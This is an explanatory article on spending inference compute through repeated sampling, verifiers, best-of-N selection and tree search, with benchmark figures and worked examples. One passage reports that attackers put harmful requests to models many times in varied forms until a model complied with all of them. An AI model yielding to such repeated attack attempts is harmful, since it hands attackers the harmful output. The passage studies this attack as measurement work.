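# Scaling inference compute through agent orchestration and tree search: capability, cost, predictability and safety evaluation

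## What it means to spend more compute when a model runs

Inference compute is the computation used to run a language model after its training is over. Many papers call it test-time compute. For years developers made language models more capable mainly by using more compute in training, with larger models and more text. Since 2024 it has also become routine to leave the trained model unchanged and use more compute on each task. The model can reason at greater length, try the same problem many times, search through partial solutions, or divide the task among copies of itself. The extra compute often improves results, but it costs money every time, and past some point further gains are very small.

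### Training, running and checking

A language model reads and writes text in tokens, which are short words or pieces of longer ones. Training sets the model's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it writes. Running the model, called inference, uses those numbers without changing them. *Scaling LLM Test-Time Compute Optimally can be More Effective* (Snell, Lee and colleagues, 2024) uses two standard approximations for the computation required. Training a model with N parameters on D tokens takes about 6ND arithmetic operations, and generating D tokens takes about 2ND. So a developer pays for training once, but somebody pays for inference on every answer, roughly in proportion to its length. For a model with 100 billion parameters, an answer of 10,000 tokens takes about 2 × 10¹⁵ operations. Operators usually limit this spending with a token budget, the most tokens a system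 may read or write on one task before the software stops it.

An agent is a language model in a loop. It chooses an action, such as running a program or opening a file, reads the result, and chooses again until it finishes or the budget runs out. The software that runs the loop is the scaffold, which many authors call a harness. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (Guo, Hao and colleagues, 2026) divides the scaffold's work into six parts: what the model can observe, what text it is given at each step, how the loop runs, which actions the model can take, where files and notes persist, and how the system checks its work and recovers from errors.

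That last part usually needs a verifier, meaning anything that scores or accepts a candidate answer. A verifier can be a set of software tests, a program that checks mathematical proofs, a second language model acting as judge, or a person. According to Anthropic's *Demystifying evals for AI agents*, checks written as code are fast, cheap and repeatable, but they can reject a valid answer in an unexpected form. A model judge is better suited to open-ended work, but developers have to calibrate it against human graders, who are slow and expensive.

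### One small task, four ways to spend

Suppose a model has to write a function that reports whether a whole number is a perfect square. The model is given a couple of tests (25 is a square, 26 is not), but hidden tests decide whether the program passes. *The State of LLM Reasoning Model Inference* (Raschka, 2025) uses a possible error in this function to explain a method for generating code. A program can take the square root in floating-point arithmetic and check whether the result is whole. This works for 25 but fails for 10¹⁶ + 1, because the computer rounds the number before taking the root and then wrongly reports a square. A version that uses exact integer arithmetic gets both right.

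The simplest way to spend more compute is to let the model run longer. The model writes a draft, runs the visible tests, reads any errors, and keeps reasoning about what could go wrong. With enough room, it may consider very large numbers and switch to integer arithmetic. This compute is serial because each step builds on the steps before it. Developers now offer it as a setting. *Controlling Reasoning Effort in LLMs* (Raschka, 2026) describes the five or six levels of reasoning effort in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models, released in July 2026. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026) found that agents at higher effort could solve more tasks in total while failing some that they had solved at lower effort. In one comparison, there was a net gain of 16 tasks despite such losses. A user who gets a single run can't tell whether the higher effort helped or hurt on their task.

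The operator can also ask for 50 separate programs. None depends on another, so the model can write them all at once. This is called parallel compute. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^k. When p is 10%, that chance is 65% for 10 attempts and more than 99% for 50. The share of tasks that at least one of k attempts solves is called coverage, or pass@k.

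High coverage isn't enough to solve a task, because somebody still has to choose which program to submit. Best-of-N makes N attempts and keeps the one that the verifier scores highest, but on the perfect-square task the visible tests would score both versions the same. OpenAI faced this problem on a larger scale at the 2024 International Olympiad in Informatics, a programming contest for school students, with a model it had built from its o1 reasoning model. Contest rules allowed 50 submissions per problem. OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) reports that the system generated many candidates and chose 50 using the public tests, tests that the model wrote itself, and a learned scoring function. It earned 213 points, whereas choosing the 50 at random would have earned 156 on average. With 10,000 submissions per problem and no selection, the score rose to 362, above the gold medal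 threshold. The model could therefore generate correct programs that the system could not reliably select when limited to 50 submissions.

Tree search spends compute on partial solutions. For the perfect-square function, the system might begin with three approaches: take a floating-point root, take an integer root, or count upward through the squares. A verifier scores each approach, the software drops the weak ones, the model extends the rest by another step, and the scoring repeats. Branches at the same level can run in parallel, but each level has to wait for the one above it. The method depends on how well the verifier judges unfinished work that can't be tested yet. A verifier biased toward short code would keep the floating-point branch and discard the right one.

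Finally, an operator can assign a team of agents, which is called orchestration. A lead agent gives subtasks to worker agents and combines their results. For example, one worker writes the function and another looks for inputs that break it. The workers run in parallel, while the lead's planning and merging are serial. This is excessive for a three-line function, but it makes more sense when a job has large, reasonably separate parts. According to Raschka, the "Ultra" setting of GPT-5.6 puts four subagents on a task, mainly to finish sooner. Other runs have used thousands.

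Serial and parallel compute differ in speed as well as in results. *Appendix B. Guest Lecture*, Liu's notes on a Stanford lecture by the OpenAI researcher Noam Brown, describes the difference as depth versus breadth. A serial run can use its own intermediate results, but step 500 can't start until step 499 has ended, even with more hardware. Parallel attempts finish sooner for the same total compute, but they can all make the same mistake. If the model uses floating-point arithmetic nine times out of ten, most of those 50 programs contain the same bug. Brown's slides, *RL for LLMs*, describe best-of-N and majority voting as faster but less compute-efficient.

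### How to read a capability curve

None of these methods changes the model, but each can change whether the function passes. It therefore helps to reserve the word "system" for a model together with its scaffold and budget. Anthropic similarly says that any test of an agent tests the scaffold and the model working together. The scaffold can have a large effect. Guo and colleagues cite SWE-agent, an early coding agent. Its developers redesigned the interface between the model and the computer, which substantially raised the agent's score on a set of real software repairs without changing the model.

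A capability curve plots a system's score against the compute it was allowed. One common form shows the performance a system has reached by the time it has used a given number of tokens. *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues, 2026) calls this a cumulative success curve.

The horizontal axis is usually logarithmic, so equal steps to the right stand for equal multiplications of compute. For example, an invented system might solve 40% of its tasks with 100,000 tokens each, 50% with 1 million and 60% with 10 million. These three points lie on a straight line, which can mislead readers into thinking the second gain is as easy as the first, when the first takes 900,000 extra tokens per task and the second takes 9 million. The score is a + b·log₁₀(C), where C is the compute and b is the gain from each tenfold increase, here ten percentage points.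 Each additional percentage point takes about 1.26 times as much compute. If the line held, reaching 70% would take 100 million tokens per task.

Forethought's *Inference Scaling & the Log-x Chart* (2025) argues that a straight line on such a chart is less impressive than it looks. Needing exponentially more compute is typical of brute force, and rerunning a model many times produces a very similar line. The line must also flatten eventually, because no system can solve more than 100% of a benchmark. Over a wide enough range, the curve is a flattened S with a nearly straight middle.

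If one system's curve on this chart sits to the left of another's, it reaches the same scores for a constant fraction of the cost, which is a useful but modest gain when costs are growing exponentially. A steeper curve is more valuable because each doubling of the budget raises the score by more. Forethought's example is alpha-beta pruning, which lets game-playing programs skip moves that cannot affect the result. It halves the exponent in the cost, which doubles the slope. If a curve levels off at a higher score, the system solves tasks that the other did not solve at any budget tried.

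These comparisons require curves that cover some of the same budgets. Forethought points out that OpenAI's o1 and o3 models had never run at the same cost on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles that are easy for people, although many readers saw a leap over o1 when OpenAI published o3's results. The most expensive version of o3 used more than 1,000 times as much compute as the cheapest o1. It cost about $3,000 per puzzle, compared with $3 for an untrained person. OpenAI had also tuned o3 for the benchmark. Some of the improvement was probably real, but the chart does not show how much.

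### From seconds to weeks

Spending compute at the moment of decision is one of the oldest ideas in AI. Snell (2026) recounts in *Moving Computation From Pretraining to Test-time* that the chess machine Deep Blue relied on tree search, and that the Go program AlphaGo surpassed human players only once search ran on top of its neural network. An August 2024 study by Snell and colleagues was among the first to examine carefully how far inference compute could replace a bigger language model. They used a version of Google's PaLM 2 and 500 competition math problems, sorted into five levels by how often the model solved each one in 2,048 tries. The model either revised its answers in sequence or searched with a verifier that scored individual steps, and it needed special training for both. Even then, revising turned around 38% of correct answers into wrong ones unless a selection step chose among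 the versions.

Choosing the method to suit the difficulty of the question roughly matched best-of-N with as little as a quarter of the compute. The better-known result compares extra inference compute with a larger model. A model M times as large takes M times as much compute to train and M times as much per token. For the same total compute, the small model can multiply its inference compute by M + 3(M − 1)/R, where R is the number of tokens generated in use divided by the number used in training. The larger model here had about 14 times the parameters, so the small one gets roughly 260 times its usual inference compute when use is light (R = 0.16), but only about 16 times when R is 22. The small model generally did better on easy and medium questions, or with light use. The larger model was usually better on hard questions, or with heavy use, and at the hardest level extra inference compute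 hardly helped. Inference compute could therefore replace only some training compute, and Snell's 2026 thesis still holds that the two are not interchangeable one for one. It adds that long runs keep users waiting and that a model working on related questions repeats much of the same work each time.

OpenAI's o1 announcement followed in September 2024, with two charts that made the idea famous. They showed accuracy on the AIME, a hard math exam for high school students with a single answer per problem, rising with compute in training and with compute at inference. The compute axes were logarithmic and had no numbers, so readers could see that accuracy rose but not how much compute it took. On the 2024 exams, o1 averaged 74% with one sample per problem, 83% with a majority vote among 64, and 93% when a learned scorer re-ranked 1,000. Accuracy therefore rose nine points with 64 samples and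 nineteen with 1,000, though the method of choosing an answer also changed.

Runs have since become far longer. According to Brown's 2026 slides, o1 worked for seconds, o3 for minutes, the OpenAI model that reached gold-medal level at the International Mathematical Olympiad for hours, and today's scaffolds for days or weeks. Part of the reason may be that some recent models can make use of more compute than they had in training. Tillman (2026), in *Two Kinds of Test-Time Scaling*, argues that early reasoning models such as o1 probably improved only up to the amount of compute per task used in training. On this view, a model trained with up to 100,000 tokens per task would do no better with a million. Some recent models seem to keep improving well beyond their training limit, perhaps only in some domains. This remains an inference because outsiders cannot see the training figures, but if it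 is right, a model's behavior with ordinary amounts of compute is a weaker guide than it used to be to what it can do with a very large amount.

Testers still have to pick a budget. When a system fails at that budget, the task may be beyond the model, or the system may have run out of tokens, as McFadyen and colleagues note. When it succeeds, the scaffold may be partly responsible. In *Implications of Large-Scale Test-Time Compute*, a 2026 conference talk, Brown argues that a single benchmark number obscures both what models can do and trends that matter for safety. If capability depends on how much compute is used and on the software around the model, it is unclear what a test of "the model" establishes.

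## Repeated attempts and the problem of choosing among them

Repeated sampling is the easiest use of inference compute to analyze, because every attempt is made the same way and only the number of attempts changes. With enough attempts, a model often produces a correct answer to a task that it usually fails. For many tasks, recognizing the correct answer among the attempts is harder than producing it.

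### How coverage grows

The coverage formula for a single task, 1 − (1 − p)^k, holds because k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k. With p = 0.05 and k = 50, the chance that every attempt fails is 0.95^50, or about 8%, which leaves a 92% chance of success. Each extra attempt removes 5% of the remaining chance of failure.

Scores on whole benchmarks rise much more slowly, because the tasks differ in difficulty. In a hypothetical benchmark of 100 tasks, a model solves each of 40 tasks half the time, each of another 30 one time in twenty, and each of the remaining 30 one time in a thousand. The table gives the expected number of tasks solved at least once.

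| Tasks | Success rate per attempt | 1 attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 1,000 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40 easy | 50% | 20 | 40 | 40 | 40 |
| 30 medium | 5% | 1.5 | 12 | 30 | 30 |
| 30 hard | 0.1% | 0.03 | 0.3 | 3 | 19 |
| All 100 | 21.5% on average | 21.5 | 52 | 73 | 89 |

Ten attempts are enough to solve the easy tasks and a hundred to solve the medium ones, but 11 hard tasks remain unsolved after a thousand. Applying the formula to the average success rate of 21.5% gives an expected 91 solved tasks after ten attempts.

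Real benchmarks show the same effect. Iyengar (2026), in *Sample, Mix, or Verify?*, looked at records of Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small open model, on 128 competition math problems from MATH. The model solved a problem in 27% of attempts on average. If all the problems were equally hard, ten attempts would give 96% coverage. The measured success rates give 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the problems. Bay and Yearick (2026) prove in *When More Sampling Hurts* that unequal difficulty can only lower coverage compared with the value the formula gives for the average success rate.

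When a benchmark has enough very hard tasks, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls roughly as a power law, in proportion to k^−b for some constant b, even though the chance of failing any single task falls exponentially. In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025) explain why. After k attempts, the model has probably solved most tasks with success rates well above 1/k, and the unsolved ones are mainly those with lower rates. The curve therefore depends on how many tasks have tiny success rates. If the density of tasks with success rate p per attempt is proportional to p^(b−1) near p = 0, the unsolved share falls as k^−b. Under mild conditions, a power law also implies a density of this form near zero.

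The simplest example is a benchmark with success rates spread evenly between 0 and 1, where b = 1. The average of (1 − p)^k is then 1/(k + 1), so 9 attempts leave 10% of the tasks unsolved and 99 attempts leave 1%. If more tasks have success rates near zero, b is smaller and the unsolved share falls more slowly. Halving that share takes 2^(1/b) times as many attempts, or 16 times as many when b = 0.25.

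Schaeffer and colleagues checked this on 128 MATH problems and on 159 harmful requests that attackers had repeatedly put to AI models in varied forms. Failures on each problem or request fell exponentially, while the averages for most models followed a power law. Llama 3 8B was an exception. Attackers got it to comply with every request within the budget, so it had no tail of nearly impossible requests, and its average failures fell faster than any power law. Such tails are hard to measure directly. *What Fixed-Rollout pass@k Evaluations Can Identify* (2026) points out that n attempts per task determine only n moments of the distribution of success rates, even with an unlimited number of tasks, so extending the curve beyond n attempts requires an assumption about the tail.

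### What repeated sampling has achieved

Bradley Brown, Juravsky and colleagues (2024) made the method widely known in *Large Language Monkeys*. They made up to 10,000 attempts per problem in math, programming and formal proofs, and coverage kept rising across that range. Coverage for the small model Gemma-2B rose from 0.02% to 7.1% on programming-contest problems. The Pythia models, which probably saw less code in training, solved none of those problems in 10,000 attempts at each.

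Their best-known result comes from SWE-bench Lite, which asks an agent to change a project's code to resolve real bug reports and feature requests. DeepSeek-Coder-V2-Instruct resolved 15.9% of the issues with one attempt and 56% with 250, while the best single-attempt system at the time resolved 43%. The 56% figure relies on the benchmark's own tests to identify the successful change, and a programmer facing a new bug usually has no such tests. For 11.3% of the issues, the tests gave inconsistent results on the same code, although leaving those issues out made little difference to the totals.

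Researchers can estimate coverage for every value of k up to n from a single batch of n attempts. They count the successes and calculate the probability that k attempts picked at random from the batch include at least one success. If 3 of 10 attempts succeeded, two random picks would both be failures with probability 7/10 × 6/9, or 47%, so the estimated coverage for two attempts is 53%.

Models have become much better at single attempts since 2024, but repeated attempts still help. On *CUA-SWE* (2026), a benchmark in which agents develop visual software, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 11 of 29 game tasks (38%) on its first attempt, 17 (59%) within two attempts and 18 (62%) within three. If all the tasks had been equally hard, three attempts would have solved about 76%, though 29 tasks are too few for precise comparisons. Some tasks remain unsolved even when many systems try them. Iyengar examined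 175 agent systems that developers had submitted to SWE-bench Verified, a curated set of 500 issues, and found 26 issues that none of them had resolved.

Training affects how much repeated attempts can add. *Why Do Reasoning Models Lose Coverage?* (2026) reports that several groups have found that training a model to reason often raises its accuracy on one attempt but lowers its coverage over many. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) reports mixed results. Reinforcement learning on math raised a Qwen model's single-attempt accuracy from 19.7% to 31.6%, but the model newly solved only 12 of 377 questions. Most of the improvement came from questions it could already solve some of the time. With 1,024 attempts, coverage rose on one of the 2024 and 2025 AIME exams and fell on the other, because a few questions had success rates of around one in a thousand.

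Results that depend on so few successes are fragile, and a lack of successes doesn't prove that a task is impossible. *Rethinking LLM Pruning via Test-Time Scaling* (2026) used 2,048 attempts per problem on the 2026 AIME and cautions that successes it didn't observe may just be rare. If a model solves a problem once in 5,000 tries on average, 2,048 attempts will all fail about two times in three.

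### Ways of choosing an answer

A perfect checker accepts every correct answer and rejects every wrong one. Proof checkers such as Lean come closest, but most tasks have no such checker. With a perfect checker, the success rate equals coverage, and extra attempts cost money but do no other harm.

For questions with a short final answer, a common way to choose among attempts is a majority vote, which takes the answer that appears most often. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts give the correct answer and the rest scatter over many different wrong ones. With enough attempts, the vote will select the correct answer even though the model is usually wrong. But if 30% are correct and 40% give the same wrong answer, adding attempts makes the vote more likely to select that wrong answer. A vote among a thousand attempts would then almost never be correct, which is worse than the 30% accuracy of a single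 attempt.

With more attempts, a vote's accuracy therefore approaches the share of problems on which the model's most common answer is correct. Bay and Yearick used published records to calculate the gap between coverage and voting accuracy. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, Llama-3-8B-Instruct reached 100% coverage, but voting leveled off at 87%. On MATH-500, a set of 500 math problems, a smaller Llama model reached 88% coverage with 256 attempts per problem, but voting leveled off at 45% after about 64 attempts. Voting also requires answers that software can compare, so it is of little use for an essay or a large program.

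Developers can instead train a scorer, or reward model, to predict how good an answer is. It can rank answers of any kind, but it still has to place a rare correct answer above many plausible wrong ones. On MATH, Brown and colleagues found that coverage, the share of problems with at least one correct attempt, rose from 82.9% with 100 attempts to 98.4% with 10,000. Over the same range, the largest accuracy gain from any of their voting and scoring methods was from 40.5% to 41.4%. The researchers also read 105 solutions with correct answers to GSM8K problems and judged the reasoning sound in more than 90% of them, so the correct answers were generally not lucky guesses, and a better scorer would have had sound reasoning to detect.

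A general-purpose language model can also act as the judge. *LLM-as-a-Verifier* (2026) used Gemini 2.5 Flash to choose among three code changes for each issue in SWE-bench Verified, one each from Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 3 Flash and MiniMax M2.5. The three models resolved 76.1% of the issues on average, the judge's choices resolved 78.2%, and perfect choices would have resolved 84.4%. The judge achieved about a quarter of the possible gain over the average and finished 1.4 points above the best of the three models.

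### The ceiling from an imperfect checker

Software tests are stricter than a judge's opinion, but a wrong program can still pass them. Consider a checker that accepts all correct answers and a fraction f of the wrong ones. On each attempt, the model produces a correct answer that the checker accepts with probability p, and a wrong answer that it accepts with probability (1 − p)f. An accepted answer is therefore correct with probability

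p / (p + (1 − p)f).

This formula does not include the number of attempts, so further attempts make the checker more likely to accept something, but they don't make an accepted answer more likely to be correct. If f = 0.05 and p = 0.05, an accepted answer is correct 51% of the time. With the same checker on a harder task, where p = 0.01, this falls to 17%.

This problem is easy to miss with a small budget. Iyengar derives the chance of ending up with a correct answer after N attempts if the system picks at random among the accepted ones. It is the ceiling multiplied by 1 − (1 − s)^N, where s = p + (1 − p)f is the chance that the checker accepts any given attempt. With p and f both at 0.05, ten attempts give 33%, not far below the 40% with a perfect checker. Fifty attempts give 51%, compared with 92% with a perfect checker. If the checker also rejected half of the correct answers, the ceiling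 would fall from 51% to 34%.

Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, measured the effect on HumanEval and MBPP, two collections of short programming tasks. They used the original tests as the checker, then used much more thorough tests that other researchers had already written to find out which accepted programs were correct. In one task, for example, a program had to return only the positive numbers from a list. A faulty version converted decimals to whole numbers, which the original tests missed because they contained only whole numbers.

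Accepted programs were wrong more often when they came from weaker models. For many of the weaker models, an accepted program was less likely to be correct than a single unchecked attempt by GPT-4o, then a leading model, and no number of attempts could have closed that gap.

The same experiments also penalized wrong programs. If a correct program earns 1 point and a wrong one loses 4, submitting an accepted program raises the expected score only when it is correct more than 80% of the time. At that ratio, the best number of attempts was five or fewer for all four models from the Llama 3.1 and Code Llama families, even when compute carried no penalty. Models tend to solve the easy tasks in the first few attempts, so later acceptances come mostly from hard tasks, where a larger share of the accepted programs are wrong. The exact numbers may not carry over to current agents, since the tasks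 were short and the models are now old. Some models could also make many more attempts before returns fell, especially when the penalty for mistakes was small. But the existence of a limit on useful attempts follows from arithmetic and applies to any checker that sometimes accepts wrong answers.

In a newer study of 17 models on HumanEval, Iyengar found that wrong programs from stronger models passed the original tests more often. The rate was 1.5% for Vicuna-7B, an early open model, and 31% for GPT-4o. This can be consistent with the earlier finding, because a stronger model also writes fewer wrong programs. For example, if the weak model is right 10% of the time and the strong one 90%, then with f at 1.5% and 31% respectively, accepted programs are correct 88% of the time for the weak model and 97% for the strong one. Because the checker's error rate depends on the model, a developer who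 switches to a better model has to measure it again.

### When more samples lower the quality

When best-of-N relies on a learned scorer, the top-scoring answer may be very good or badly overrated, and both become more likely as N grows.

In *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, Huang, Block and colleagues (2025) analyze this trade-off. Suppose quality runs from 0 to 1 and the scorer has a root-mean-square error of ε over the answers the model normally gives. A small average error still allows large errors on rare answers. If a kind of answer appears once in N attempts, the scorer can overrate it by up to ε√N, because that adds only (1/N) × (ε√N)² = ε² to the mean squared error. With ε = 0.05, the scorer could overrate a one-in-a-hundred answer by 0.5, which is half the scale. Best-of-100 has a good chance of generating that answer and picking it because of its inflated score.

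Ignoring constants and logarithms, Huang and colleagues' upper bound on the loss in quality is C/N + ε√N, where C is large when the model rarely produces good answers. The first term shrinks as extra attempts produce better answers, while the second grows as they expose more of the scorer's mistakes. The bound is lowest when N is roughly (C/ε)^(2/3). They also construct cases in which the loss itself grows with N, so the decline in quality is not just an artifact of the bound. In an experiment on GSM8K with a public reward model, accuracy rose with N and then fell, even though the scores of the chosen answers stayed high.

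Their remedy is an algorithm that sets a score cutoff and picks at random among the answers above it, instead of always taking the top-scoring one. It weights each answer in proportion to how far its score exceeds the cutoff. This limits how much a high score can raise a rare answer's chances. The guaranteed quality no longer falls as the number of attempts grows, but the user has to choose how cautious the rule should be.

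Not every scorer gets worse with more attempts. Iyengar shows that best-of-N accuracy eventually approaches the share of correct answers among those with the very highest scores. That share can be high or low. On SWE-bench Verified, taking the top-scored code change was better than accepting any change above a fixed score when there were at least two attempts. With only one attempt, rejecting changes that scored below 0.5 reduced the share of resolved issues from 32.5% to 25.1%, because some rejected changes were correct and there were no others to replace them.

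### Better checkers and combinations of them

If checkers are the bottleneck, improving them should help, and the ceiling formula gives an idea of how much. With p = 0.05, cutting f from 5% to 0.5% raises the ceiling from 51% to 91%. Requiring answers to pass two checkers that each accept 5% of wrong answers could raise it to 95% if their errors were independent, because only 0.25% of wrong answers would pass both. The ceiling would stay at 51% if the same wrong answers fooled both checkers.

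Saad-Falcon, Buchanan and colleagues (2025), in *Shrinking the Generation-Verification Gap with Weak Verifiers*, combined 33 reward models and model judges into a system called Weaver. Weaver converts their scores into yes-or-no votes and drops the least useful verifiers. It then estimates how reliable the rest are, mostly from how often pairs of them agree, using correct answers for only about 1% of the questions. This is possible because the verifiers' accuracies determine how often they agree if their errors are independent. Weaver gives more weight to the reliable verifiers and chooses the answer most likely to be correct.

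The table compares ways of choosing among 100 answers that Llama 3.3 70B generated for each question. GPQA Diamond consists of graduate-level science questions, and the average also includes two broad tests of knowledge and reasoning.

| Way of choosing | MATH-500 | GPQA Diamond | Average of four benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| First answer, no choice | 78.0% | 42.9% | 68.4% |
| Majority vote | 83.0% | 47.4% | 72.2% |
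| One top-ranked reward model | 78.2% | 49.7% | 72.7% |
| Plain average of ten reward models | 75.4% | 41.3% | 69.1% |
| Weaver | 93.4% | 72.1% | 87.7% |
| Perfect checker | 98.6% | 81.0% | 91.9% |

Weaver captured about four-fifths of the gain that a perfect checker would have given, while the plain average of ten reward models barely improved on the first answer. The figures in the last row are somewhat inflated, because three of the four benchmarks are multiple-choice and a hundred attempts can include the right option by luck. Running more than 30 verifiers on every answer takes a lot of compute, so the researchers trained a small model, with 400 million parameters, to imitate Weaver's combined scores. It kept 98.7% of Weaver's accuracy.

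Later evidence is less encouraging about how widely this works. Iyengar used the Weaver team's released scores for an older Llama model on a set of 646 GPQA questions. Choosing the answer with the highest Weaver score got 86% to 93% of MATH-500 problems right, depending on the number of attempts, but only about 43% of the GPQA questions. Choosing with a single call to a model judge got 46% to 49% of the GPQA questions right.

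Shared mistakes also limit how much additional judges help. In the same data, at least six of eight model judges accepted a third of the wrong MATH-500 answers. Replacing one judge call with a majority vote of nine raised the acceptance of correct answers from 93.1% to 95.5% and of wrong ones from 50.7% to 53.4%, and final accuracy hardly changed. On GPQA, the judges' mistakes overlapped less, and nine calls added 4.8 points when there were 64 answers to choose from. A developer can't tell in advance which case applies, and has to test the judges on answers already known to be right or wrong.

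## Tree search over partial solutions

Repeated sampling uses as much compute on an attempt that goes wrong in its first line as on one that is nearly right. In tree search, a verifier scores partial solutions, so the system can abandon bad ones early and use its compute on better ones. In *Tree of Thoughts*, Yao, Yu and colleagues (2023) tested the idea on the Game of 24, in which a player combines four numbers with basic arithmetic to make 24. When GPT-4 wrote out its working in a single pass, it solved 4% of 100 fairly hard games. About 60% of its attempts could no longer succeed after the first of three steps.

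### The search loop

The search software keeps a tree of nodes. The root is the task, and every node below it is some amount of work on that task. With the numbers 4, 9, 10 and 13, one node under the root is 13 − 9 = 4, which leaves 4, 4 and 10. Below it might come 10 − 4 = 6, which leaves 4 and 6, and then 4 × 6 = 24 finishes the game. The software repeats four steps until it finds a solution or runs out of budget:

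1. Select a node to extend, usually by starting at the root and choosing one child at each level.
2. Expand that node by asking the model for one or more next steps.
3. Score the result with a test, a trained scorer or a model acting as judge.
4. Pass the score back up the tree, updating the average of every node on the path to the root.

The selection step has to balance two aims. Extending the best branch so far makes use of what the search has learned, but a branch with a low score may only have had one unlucky visit. Monte Carlo tree search, the family of algorithms behind AlphaGo, usually handles this with the UCT rule (short for upper confidence bounds applied to trees). It gives each child the score

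Q + c√(ln N / n)

and picks the highest. Q is the average result from that child and everything below it, n is the number of visits to the child, and N is the number of visits to its parent. The constant c sets how much weight goes to branches that the search has neglected. The table works through a parent with ten visits and c = 1.

| Child | Average value Q | Visits n | Exploration bonus | UCT score |
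|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.6 | 6 | 0.62 | 1.22 |
| B | 0.5 | 3 | 0.88 | 1.38 |
| C | 0.2 | 1 | 1.52 | 1.72 |

The rule picks C, the least explored child, although it has the lowest value. If that visit also returns 0.2, C's score drops to 1.30 and the rule picks B next, with a score of 1.39. If B then returns 0.9, its average rises from 0.5 to 0.6. With c = 0.1, the rule would have picked A at the start, because the bonuses would have been too small to change the order set by the values.

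A node can hold a line of reasoning, as in the Game of 24, or an agent's state after several actions, such as the files it has edited and the commands it has run. It can also hold a whole program, with revised versions as its children. The choice largely determines how good the scores can be, because a computer can test a program by running it but can't do the same with a partial argument.

### What branching costs and pruning saves

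A full tree grows exponentially with depth. If every node has five children, the tree has 155 nodes below the root at a depth of three and more than 12 million at a depth of ten. Keeping only the best five nodes at each level reduces these counts to 55 and 230, so the number of nodes grows linearly with depth. Scoring the nodes takes additional compute. Yao and colleagues, for example, had GPT-4 judge each proposed step three times.

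Pruning depends on accurate scores. If only one branch leads to a solution and the verifier keeps it 90% of the time at each level, the branch survives ten levels only 35% of the time. UCT tolerates scoring errors better because it does not delete branches, and a child's exploration bonus grows while the search visits its siblings. But this bonus grows only logarithmically, so a promising branch with a bad early score can go a long time without a second visit.

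In the Game of 24, GPT-4 proposed the steps and labeled each one as sure, maybe or impossible. The search solved 45% of the games when it kept one candidate per step and 74% when it kept five. Yao and colleagues found that a hundred independent attempts per game included a correct solution for only 49% of the games. The search wrote about 5,500 tokens per game and the independent attempts about 6,700, so the advantage did not come from more text. The search cost more, at $0.74 per game against $0.47, but the extra money would have bought about 57 more attempts, which would probably not have closed the 25-point gap.

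When GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 judged them, the success rate fell to 64%, from 74% with GPT-4 in both roles. When GPT-3.5 proposed and GPT-4 judged, it fell to 31%. Proposing good steps mattered more in this game than judging them well, probably because it is fairly easy to see that three small numbers can't reach 24.

On 20 small crosswords, the search filled in one word at a time and backtracked whenever GPT-4 judged that some remaining clue had become impossible to fill. This pruning helped on average but discarded some solvable branches. The pruned search solved 4 puzzles, but GPT-4 sometimes rejected correct boards because it did not recognize rare words. It took "agend", an obsolete form of "agendum", for a typing error. Without pruning, the search reached the correct solution to 4 puzzles, 3 of which the pruned search had failed to solve within its 100 steps, but it submitted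 only one of those 4 solutions and filled in fewer correct words overall.

### From reasoning steps to an agent's actions

*Language Agent Tree Search Unifies Reasoning, Acting, and Planning in Language Models* (Zhou, Yan and colleagues, 2023) extended the method to agents that use tools. Its system, LATS, combined UCT with scores and reflections from the model. LATS scored each state after the model saw the result of its action, giving some weight to actions the model proposed repeatedly. After a failed run, the model wrote a short reflection on what had gone wrong, which later runs could read.

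On 100 questions that required an agent to combine facts from at least two Wikipedia articles, LATS with GPT-3.5 answered 63% correctly, using 50 runs with five candidate actions per step. Taking the best of 250 independent attempts gave 42%. LATS's accuracy fell to 58% without the written reflections, to 42% with a simple depth-first search in place of UCT, and to 37% without the model's own scores. But the test environment gave every method feedback on whether its answer was correct. LATS used this feedback to identify failed runs and decide when to stop, and it would not have that feedback in ordinary use.

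Programming tasks better show how the method performs without an answer key, because the model can write its own tests. On HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks, GPT-4 scored 92.7% with LATS and 80.1% with a single attempt. A simpler method that repeatedly revised one program in response to feedback scored 91.0%, so most of the gain came from the feedback, not the tree. These results are from 2023 models that answered without long reasoning, so they don't show how much an external tree adds to a newer model that already reconsiders its steps as it reasons.

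Repairing real software takes longer and gives more opportunities to go wrong. *SWE-Search* (Antoniades, Örwall and colleagues, 2024) uses a search tree in which each node contains the state of a code project and the agent's history. The scaffold stores these states much as version-control software stores revisions, so the agent can return to any of them. SWE-Search adds two terms to the UCT rule, αe^(−β(d−1)) and −γ√d, where d is the node's depth. The first encourages exploration near the root, and the second discourages very long branches. A model acting as judge reads the whole history and gives a score with a written explanation, which the agent sees when it tries again from an earlier state. At the end, several copies of the model debate up to five candidate repairs and choose one.

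The table shows the share of the 300 issues in SWE-bench Lite that each model resolved, with the same agent and tools in both columns.

| Model | Agent without search | SWE-Search |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 25.7% | 31.0% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 13.0% | 17.0% |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 18.0% | 24.7% |
| DeepSeek-V2.5 | 16.3% | 21.0% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 13.6% | 17.7% |

The average gain is about five points. Antoniades and colleagues report it as 23%, dividing each gain by the score with search. Dividing by the score without search gives about 30%. The experiment compares a search of up to 100 iterations with one ordinary run, so it shows that extra compute helped, but not that tree search was the best way to use it. Several independent runs followed by the same debate would have been a more informative baseline.

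### Going wider or deeper

UCT comes from games, where a position has a fixed list of legal moves. A language model can always write another answer to the same prompt, so a node has no fixed number of possible children. Many systems therefore limit the number, for example to five per node. This loses the main strength of repeated sampling, which is that the hundredth attempt may be the first to succeed. UCT also can't easily be used to decide when to add a child, because a child that doesn't exist yet has no visit count or average score.

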